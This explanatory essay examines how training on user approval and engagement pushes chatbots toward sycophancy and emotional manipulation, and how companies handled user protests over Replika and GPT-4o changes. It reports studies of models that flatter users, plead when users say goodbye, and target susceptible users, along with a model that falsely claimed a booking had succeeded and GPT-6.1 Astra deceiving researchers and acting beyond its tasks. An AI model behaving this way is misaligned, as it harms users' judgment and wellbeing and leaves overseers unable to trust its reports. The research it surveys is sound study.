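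OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Weighing long-term satisfaction should help with behavior that people tire of, much as Facebook's longer tests counted against clickbait, but it may do less for a dependent user. The lonely man could report satisfaction every month for two years while losing touch with his friends.

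### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested more directly whether user approval favors flattery in general, not just at one company. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

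These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how much chatbots flatter people today. The experiments on users are more relevant today because they concern what people like. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. Those who got the endorsing version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it for similar questions.

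Effects on judgment were larger in two further experiments, which used imagined conflicts and had about 800 participants each. Telling participants that the advice came from a human or from an AI did not change how much it swayed them. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

Training can magnify even a 9% advantage in ratings. Suppose raters prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, that answer scores only about 0.2 points higher. But a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will flatter every time, even though raters would prefer candor 45% of the time. Partly for this reason, companies limit how hard they push a model toward a high score, so the real effect is weaker, but training still favors flattery.

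The experiments compared only approval and disapproval, and participants might have liked a neutral answer as much as approval. The researchers say they tried neutral answers but found that people often read them as approval. They also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. Personality, age and attitudes to AI made little difference to how much participants preferred the flattering version. If that holds more widely, ordinary users supply most of the approval that trains a model to flatter, while the worst effects may fall on a few people who are much more attached to it.

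### What Claude users approved of and what they regretted

In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that people were secretly persecuting them. In others, it had written a user's messages to a romantic partner word for word, over 50 or more exchanges. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

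The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, the interactions that the classifiers flagged as moderately or severely risky had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When the harm had visibly occurred, ratings depended on its type. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people acted against their own values in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which people adopted a false belief got more than average, presumably because they still believed it. So ratings do reflect harm if the user notices it before rating.

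The ratings are imperfect evidence because each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. People who leave ratings are also not typical users. But if risky conversations had generally put people off, they should have received lower ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would pass this preference on to the model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to run someone's life and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Giving it more answers to choose from hardly changed how often it chose a harmful one.

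That preference model made the behavior neither better nor worse. This is fairly good news, because a model built from raw clicks would probably have made it worse, but a company that wants less of the behavior still has to train against it deliberately. The system that graded the answers was also inconsistent, which could hide a small effect in either direction.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

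Clicks at least ask users for an opinion. Some companies have trained on something simpler, which is whether the user keeps talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the companion app Chai did this. They labeled a chatbot's reply y = 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and y = 0 if the conversation ended sooner. Then they trained a reward model to estimate

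R = P(y = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

In the live app, the chatbot drafted several replies (four in the early tests) and sent the one with the highest R. The method did not require employees to define what made a reply engaging or users to rate replies. As the researchers increased the training data from 62,000 to 24 million examples, the gain in conversation length grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, reaching about 50%. In their best A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

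Irvine and colleagues reasoned that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. This is often true, but a study of how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes shows that people also keep talking for other reasons.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 200 short chats on each of six companion apps, ending each chat by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies.

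The researchers next tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Another 1,137 people read one of the same goodbyes and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds the user stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
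| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 43% were polite and 75% repeated that they were leaving. The simplest version of Chai's labeling counts any answer from the user as success, so it would label the guilt-inducing message as engaging even if the user answered, "sorry, I really have to go."

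As the last column shows, physical restraint and pleading made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that watched retention closely would have a reason to remove them. People stayed six times as long after the hint as after the neutral goodbye, and the hint had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. Ordinary commercial testing would therefore tend to eliminate restraint and pleading but keep the hint. However, people formed these intentions after reading a single exchange in an invented app, and staying another minute and a half is far from dependence.

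It's also unclear where the apps' manipulative replies came from. The companies may have asked for them, the models may have learned them from fiction in which characters cling to each other, or users may have written clingy characters. Chai had publicly described training for engagement, yet of the five apps that showed any manipulation, it had the lowest rate. Training on engagement can reward manipulation, but evidently it doesn't alone determine how often an app manipulates users.

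### Models that single out susceptible users

The behavior described so far reaches all users, but a model could also learn to treat dependent users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users to take drugs if they seemed to want to, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

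In the most important version, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with the other 98%.

Standard tests would probably miss manipulation that affects only a small share of users. If 2% of users are susceptible and their approval rises by 30 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 0.6 points, which looks like a small improvement. A tester who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat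 better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulation made susceptible users easy to identify because the model could read the researchers' descriptions of them, which implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users come without such descriptions, but some reveal similar information in their messages. Sharma and colleagues found people telling Claude things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asking whether to shower or eat first.

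Later evidence partly supports this account. The GPT-4o update, which added users' clicks to the model's training, coincided with a sharp rise in sycophancy, and the Claude ratings showed that real users, too, reward some harmful conversations. Neither shows that a released model treats susceptible people differently from everyone else. To find out, a company would have to compare how its model answers the same question from users who seem dependent and users who don't.

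### What the New York Times reported about OpenAI

OpenAI has said that it misjudged test results when it released the April model. The Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, emphasizes the company's pursuit of growth more. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, which the newspaper called "too eager to keep the conversation going". Managers overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

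The two versions are compatible. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, so the "positive signals" it mentioned could well have included people returning. But the two versions suggest different remedies. If the problem was a missing test for sycophancy, adding one should largely solve it. If managers were under pressure to bring people back, they could feel the same pressure when a new test gives an inconvenient result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that badly needed to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars from investors.

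The Times also counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine were hospitalized and three died. This count covers only known cases, so it isn't a rate, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. The Times reported that OpenAI had not seen how widespread disturbing conversations were. The A/B tests could not have revealed this, because they count someone who is losing touch with reality and opens ChatGPT every day as a retained user.

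*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a Times investigation republished in The Star, asks in its introduction whether the changes that had already made ChatGPT safer would hurt OpenAI's growth.

### Whether companies want sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and use their products. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that the company wanted people to approve of ChatGPT and come back to it, and accepted the sycophancy that resulted until it became embarrassing. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its main reward signal had been working against it. A company that wanted flattery for its own sake would have needed neither. Chai, by contrast, openly trained for longer conversations, though it wasn't aiming for flattery either.

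Sycophancy also falls when a company measures it and trains against it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had dropped from 14.5% to under 6%. It had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training, so the same kind of process that had increased flattery in April could also reduce it. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they may not have covered the kind of support in a quarrel that Cheng and colleagues studied. The trend at Anthropic is less encouraging, since the share of user-rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the models, the users or the group who chose to give ratings had changed.

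Business customers give companies another reason to avoid sycophancy. If a chatbot tells the programmer that her faulty code is excellent, she finds out when it fails, and her employer is paying for code that works. AI companies can train models on tasks like hers by running the code, so that flattery earns no reward. But a model can assess code accurately and still flatter users about a family quarrel, because no test shows whether advice about a sister was right. Pressure from business customers therefore protects the lonely man only if candor about code carries over to personal conversations, and none of these studies tested that.

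Long-run trust is a limited safeguard against flattery. Some people probably stop trusting a chatbot that praises everything, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised trust, at least over one conversation. Trust should fall once people trace a bad outcome back to the chatbot, as the Claude users who regretted their messages did, but someone who has adopted a false belief may never make that connection.

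Reducing sycophancy can also lower user approval, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-5. The Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy of not optimizing for time spent, because it is based on the number of users, not their hours. Dependent users would contribute little to the increase, since most already open the app every day. OpenAI had to turn occasional users into daily ones to meet the goal, and anything that makes a chatbot more pleasant to come back to would help, whether or not it is good for users.

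## What happens when users object to a fix

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering or less affectionate will soon hear complaints from users who preferred the old version. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such complaints in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a product gets worse, customers can leave (exit) or stay and push for changes (voice). Loyal customers are slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to have an effect. Whether customers leave or complain, the company learns that something is wrong and has a reason to fix it.

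Complaints from dependent users can discourage a company from fixing harmful behavior. A lonely man seldom complains when his AI companion keeps him up until three in the morning. If the company then makes the companion less warm, he thinks the product has gotten worse, so he posts on Reddit and threatens to cancel. The company hears far more from him about the fix than about the harm.

A user who objects to a fix may have a point. Some fixes are clumsy, and taking away something a person depends on can hurt them. Replika and OpenAI have both faced large user protests over such changes, and both partly reversed them.

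### Replika in February and March 2023

Replika's paying users could engage in erotic roleplay with their companions. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject."

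People wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Replika's owner, Luka, gave only users who had signed up before February 1 the option to return to their original companion, including erotic roleplay.

The adults had a fair complaint, because the fix was much broader than the problem the regulator had raised. The restoration also matched that problem only roughly, since the cutoff sorted users by when they had joined rather than by age.

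De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their mood.

| Reddit posts | Before February 3 | From February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

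The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change very probably caused the rise. They also read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad. Sixty tied the sadness to changes in the person's Replika, and 40 to losing it altogether.

Mentions of mental health problems stayed rare even after the update, though a search for set phrases will miss many of them. Refunds came up five times as often. Luka had evidence of both distress and lost income at the same time. Both favored bringing the feature back, so it is hard to tell from the decision which one motivated the company.

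De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users. In one survey, 101 users felt closer on average to their Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favorite brand 47. The researchers recruited both groups from fan communities, where the most devoted users gather.

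### GPT-4o from August 2025 to April 2026

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, without advance notice, on August 7, 2025. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and its old conversations opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was at least partly a fix, although OpenAI did not mainly present it that way. It said that GPT-5 was a better model and that it wanted to spare people a confusing menu. But it also listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and a few days earlier it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

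The protest began within hours. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. Some people announced that they had canceled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

The next day, August 8, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit around noon that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. By August 12 every paying user had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People on the free plan did not get it back.

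On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever model the user had selected. On September 27, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Paying users could keep GPT-4o for most purposes, but perhaps not for the conversations that mattered most to users who were attached to it.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and a choice of tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers kept access to it in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also left a version available to outside developers.

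The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that it meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. But ChatGPT had around 800 million users in total by then, so the true number could be several times higher. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the percentage covers all users or only the paying users who could choose GPT-4o. If it covers all users and one in twenty paid, about 2% of paying users were still choosing GPT-4o.

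Users protested again, and this time OpenAI went ahead. The campaign was more active on X in February than in August, but the volume of protest was a poor guide to the income at risk. The August change had reached everyone without warning, including people with work in progress, while by February nearly all users had switched to other models. If 100,000 people had each canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. By then it also faced lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions.

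### Who protested, and what they wanted

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work and other practical tasks, about 27% described attachment to it as a companion, and about 6% described both. A programmer who used GPT-4o for work could be counted in the first group without being dependent on it.

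Lai then compared posts that mentioned losing a choice with posts that did not. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made such claims. Lai found no clear difference in expressions of grief. These are associations, based on matching words in posts from only 381 accounts, but they suggest that asking users first would have reduced the anger about rights much more than the grief.

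Lai also uses Hirschman's distinction to explain why few of these people talked about going elsewhere. Many believed their companion existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. If Rui can't exist in any other product, leaving OpenAI won't bring him back, and protest is the only option that might.

In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. (A post could give two reasons.) Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access.

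Another 21% of posts (5,746) objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the rerouting of sensitive chats and other safety measures. These users were opposing the kind of fix that OpenAI had made to protect them. Some probably had good reason, since a filter doesn't protect anyone when it interrupts a novelist writing a murder scene.

Wu has so far checked only the sorting by reason, on a sample of 200 posts. The full set of posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and a campaign hashtag attracts campaigners. Neither study measured dependence, so nobody knows what share of the protesters were dependent users.

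Some users may have used GPT-4o to write their appeals for its return. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o", in a thread that Kellogg (2025) reproduces. Another poster disagreed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That is plausible, but people who draft everything with a chatbot will also draft their complaints with it, and doing so doesn't make those complaints false.

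### Why withdrawal can do harm

For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, then had a language model pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The model classified 91% of 1,000 test posts correctly. They ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers interpreted them.

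Users described harm from using companions and from losing them. One user kept choosing the chatbot over preparing for exams. Others gave up sleep and time with people, or kept paying for a subscription because they could not bear to lose access. Another user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, and one considered a character dead after an update changed its personality. A minor who had used an app to manage their mental health could no longer use it because of their age. Some users accepted that younger users needed limits, but they wanted those limits to target sexual content, and they wanted time to adjust.

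The researchers searched for distress, so the study can't show how common any of this is. They also could only infer the writers' ages. The study does show that the same kind of user can be harmed by both use and withdrawal.

Dependence helps explain why users object. If a lonely man calms himself by talking to his AI companion, suddenly removing it upsets him and takes away his usual way of coping. In Replika's case, the companion itself also seemed to reject the user. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy people may be fine after losing a favorite chatbot, but that some could grieve as they would for a friend.

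A company therefore has a real reason to consider waiting, and the reason has a limit. Suppose a behavior does h units of harm a month and withdrawing it does W units once. Waiting t months helps users only if it lowers W by more than

h × t

Suppose the behavior does 10 units of harm a month, and three months of preparation would cut the harm of withdrawal from 100 units to 60. Waiting those three months adds 30 units of harm but prevents 40, so it is worthwhile. Waiting another six months without preparing anyone adds 60 units and prevents none. If new users become attached in the meantime, the harm of withdrawal also rises.

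A company that wants to keep the income can also justify delaying a fix by saying that its users would suffer, and this can remain true however long the delay lasts. Outsiders can check whether the company sets an end date, stops new people from starting, and helps existing users prepare, even though they can't observe its motive.

By this standard, both companies have a mixed record. Replika closed the old version to new users, which stopped the number of attached users from growing, but it set no end date in its March offer. OpenAI reopened GPT-4o to all paying users, including new subscribers, and at first said only that it would watch usage. It left out free users, who could presumably be just as distressed by losing the model. Excluding them fits concern about subscriptions better than concern about distress, although running an extra model for hundreds of millions of people would have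 been expensive.

### Sudden removal, gradual change, notice and choice

| Method | Example | What it spares users | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden removal | Replika, February 2023; GPT-4o, August 2025 | Further exposure to the behavior | Shock, and anger at having no say |
| Gradual change | Character.AI's time limits before its under-18 ban | Losing everything at once | The harm, until the change is complete |
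| Notice | GPT-4o, January 2026 | Surprise | The loss itself |
| Option to keep the old version | Replika, March 2023; GPT-4o for paying users, August 2025 | The loss | The harm, for those who choose it |

Only the last of these, letting users return to the old version, has much experimental evidence behind it. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100. Users who read that their companion had turned cold and now rejected them gave an average rating of 51. The average was 39 among those who read the same thing but could go back to the old version, and 8 among those who read that nothing had changed. The option therefore reduced the expected distress but left most of it. Oddly, offering the option when nothing had changed raised the average to 16, perhaps because people began to suspect a hidden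 change.

People were reacting to an imagined update, and they may react more strongly to a real one. Their responses still suggest that the option helps, but those who take it are likely to include the people most attached to the old behavior, whom the fix was meant to protect.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o illustrates both effects. After GPT-5 became the default, almost everyone switched to it within six months, while GPT-4o was still available in the menu. The change of default accounted for most of this shift and caused very little distress. The remaining users had kept choosing GPT-4o every day, so its final removal affected far fewer people but probably hurt each of them more.

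Advance notice lets people save their chats, look for other support and say goodbye, which some of the August protesters said they had wanted to do. It also gives them time to organize a protest. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, which some users would consider short, and the campaign peaked around the day of the retirement. A company that fears protest therefore has a reason to give less notice than its users need.

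Many users would notice even a slow change, since those in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues recognized a character by its wording, its emojis and even its punctuation. A companion that grows slightly more distant every week might be worse than one that changes once with an explanation. Becker and Murphy's theory, which predicts that strong addictions end abruptly, also gives some reason to doubt that a gradual change suits the most dependent users. None of these studies compared slow and fast changes directly.

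Users can mourn a companion even when an upgrade makes it more capable. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 302 users, an upgrade that improved the companion's command of language raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. An upgrade that let it talk to thousands more people, and love hundreds of them, raised it to 40. Participants agreed that both upgraded versions were technically more capable.

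### Whether adults' stated wishes should decide

Many of the protesters made a moral claim as well as a complaint. Set out step by step, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Adults are usually the best judges of what is good for their own lives.
2. The people who object know what the product does to them, because they have used it for months or years.
3. What they say they want is what they would want on reflection.
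4. The behavior mainly affects the people who choose it.
5. A company should not overrule an adult's considered wishes about matters that mainly affect that adult.

So the company should keep the behavior available to adults who ask for it.

Users' objections to a fix deserve serious consideration. An engineer in San Francisco knows very little about what a companion chatbot does for a widower in Leeds. Johnson thought that some socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. A company that says it is overruling users for their own good may also be trying to avoid lawsuits.

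People with self-control problems pose a difficulty for the third premise. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, a man who opens the app on Friday night would have voted on Monday to make it less tempting. If he complains an hour after his AI companion becomes less affectionate, his complaint reflects what he wants on Friday rather than what he wanted on Monday. Altman accepted a version of this in his August 2025 post, which Kellogg reproduces. He endorsed the principle "treat adult users like adults", but added that this would sometimes mean pushing back on users, and that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to.

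But the campaign for GPT-4o lasted more than seven months, longer than an impulse usually lasts, although Wu did not follow individual users to see whether they changed their minds. A company could separate impulsive requests from lasting ones by letting people request the old version and delivering it a day or a week later, much as the limits in the phone experiment took effect only the next day. Someone who requests it in advance every month has a much stronger claim to it than someone who asks on impulse late at night.

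Users' later opinions are relevant to the second premise as well as the third. Altman worried about users who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but don't realize that it is nudging them away from their longer-term well-being. These users may not know how two years of conversations have affected them, even though they know how the conversations feel. If most former users said a year later that they were glad the behavior was gone, that would count heavily against the protest.

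Users' later approval would not be conclusive, because people may come to approve of losing an AI companion, or of keeping one, simply because they have got used to it. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs went on rating those conversations highly. The fairest test would survey people before the change, soon after it and a year later, and compare them with similar people who kept the old version. None of the studies of either protest did this, so the claim about later regret is still a prediction.

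The fourth premise is the weakest, because a chatbot's behavior also affects people other than the users who want to keep it. Replika's change began with a concern about children. A chatbot that always takes a man's side against his sister affects the sister. Users' wishes also influence the product everyone else gets. OpenAI says that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which hundreds of millions of people then used.

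Critics see this as giving in. Psychiatric Times' *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025) argues that OpenAI relaxed its protections after users complained that the safer model was cold. The article gives no measurements, and a model can be warm without flattering users. Its claim also conflicts with complaints from GPT-4o's admirers that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails that discouraged close relationships. OpenAI seems to have made its models friendlier in tone but stricter in some of their behavior. No outside test described here shows how these changes affected dependent users overall.

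OpenAI has struggled to apply its principle of treating adults like adults. In October 2025, Altman used it to justify allowing erotica for verified adults, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). OpenAI repeated the principle when it retired GPT-4o, even though adults were asking to keep the model. In March 2026, the company shelved the erotic chatbot indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect users and society, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

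The argument supports letting adults keep an AI behavior that they chose in a calm moment and that does little harm to others. It gives much less support for making that behavior the default, which would give it to people who haven't asked for it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reported that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1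 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

No member of the public had used GPT-6.1 Astra or become attached to it, so OpenAI did not have to consider harm to users from losing it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month and stayed available, so customers kept everything they already had. OpenAI gave up whatever extra income a better model would have brought in, and perhaps some ground to competitors.

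Besides timing, the case differed from GPT-4o in how customers felt about the behavior. A model that deceives its operators and exceeds its instructions alarms business customers, who would welcome a fix, while many users enjoyed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI might therefore have shelved a deceptive model even if people had already been using it, and might have released a charming one that failed a test for emotional reliance.

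Pre-release tests are better at catching deception than dependence. A tester may need only an afternoon to catch a model lying, but users take longer to become attached. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and ten months passed before its leaders received a wave of strange emails, in March 2025, from users who felt uniquely understood. A company can still test a new model for behavior that tends to make people attached, such as flattering them or pleading when they say goodbye, and remove it before release, when no users have grown attached to it.

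## Whether AI users can leave and how rivals change the incentive

A company that stops its companion chatbot, before release, from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye may lose customers to a rival whose chatbot does plead. How many it loses depends partly on how easily people can switch chatbots and partly on what makes them want to switch.

### What a user loses by switching

Someone who switches chatbots can lose the old one's memory of past conversations, its connections to files and other software, its familiar personality, and the habits that made it quick to use.

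The boldest claims about lock-in concern memory. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls it "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created", because an assistant that has learned about someone for years is painful to replace. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that when the memories are intimate, leaving is psychologically as well as practically difficult. These arguments are theoretical, but companies also treat memory as an obstacle to switching. When Google announced a tool for importing memories, Sanglaji (2026) wrote in *Make the switch* that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

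*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI about why they chose their main assistant. Zou works for Profound, a company that sells services in this market. Gemini's users gave switching costs the lowest score of any group, 2.9 out of 5. Claude's users gave habit the lowest score of any group, 3.3, which is still above the middle of the scale.

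*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) calls switching costs negligible, but its 388 respondents came mainly from technology forums. One of its results also suggests some inertia. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain the gap, but people who have already left one chatbot may also be harder to please.

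The best evidence that personality matters is the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

### How many people use more than one chatbot

In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4% of active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and the average was 2.83. In Zou's sample, which is closer to the general population of AI users, four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task.

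ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of her respondents, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. In the previous month, however, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. Most respondents can therefore try a rival by opening an app they already know.

Awan and colleagues' respondents reported 49 switches to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral as a main tool, 40 of them from ChatGPT. Most people started with ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that it loses users unusually fast. Both surveys also covered only one point in time, so they can't show what share of users each company keeps from month to month.

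People who use several chatbots can partly leave one of them. If ChatGPT declines to tell a man that his sister is entirely to blame, he can ask Grok instead and keep using ChatGPT for everything else. OpenAI would still count him as a retained user and would lose much less income than if he had left completely. When people use several chatbots, a fix can therefore cost the company less, but it can also be less effective because they can get the harmful answer elsewhere.

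### What import tools carry across

In early 2026, Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for people switching from other chatbots. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* describes a process that takes under a minute. The user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored about them, and then pastes that list into Claude's memory settings. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompt, which covers personal details, projects, preferred tools, instructions about tone and any corrections the user has made.

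Jimenez (2026) writes in *Claude import memory is just a prompt not a migration* that no data passes directly between the companies and that anyone could have done the same thing in 2023. He is right about the mechanism, but a crude tool can still save people trouble. A bigger weakness is that the list comes from the old chatbot's answer, which can leave things out or make them up.

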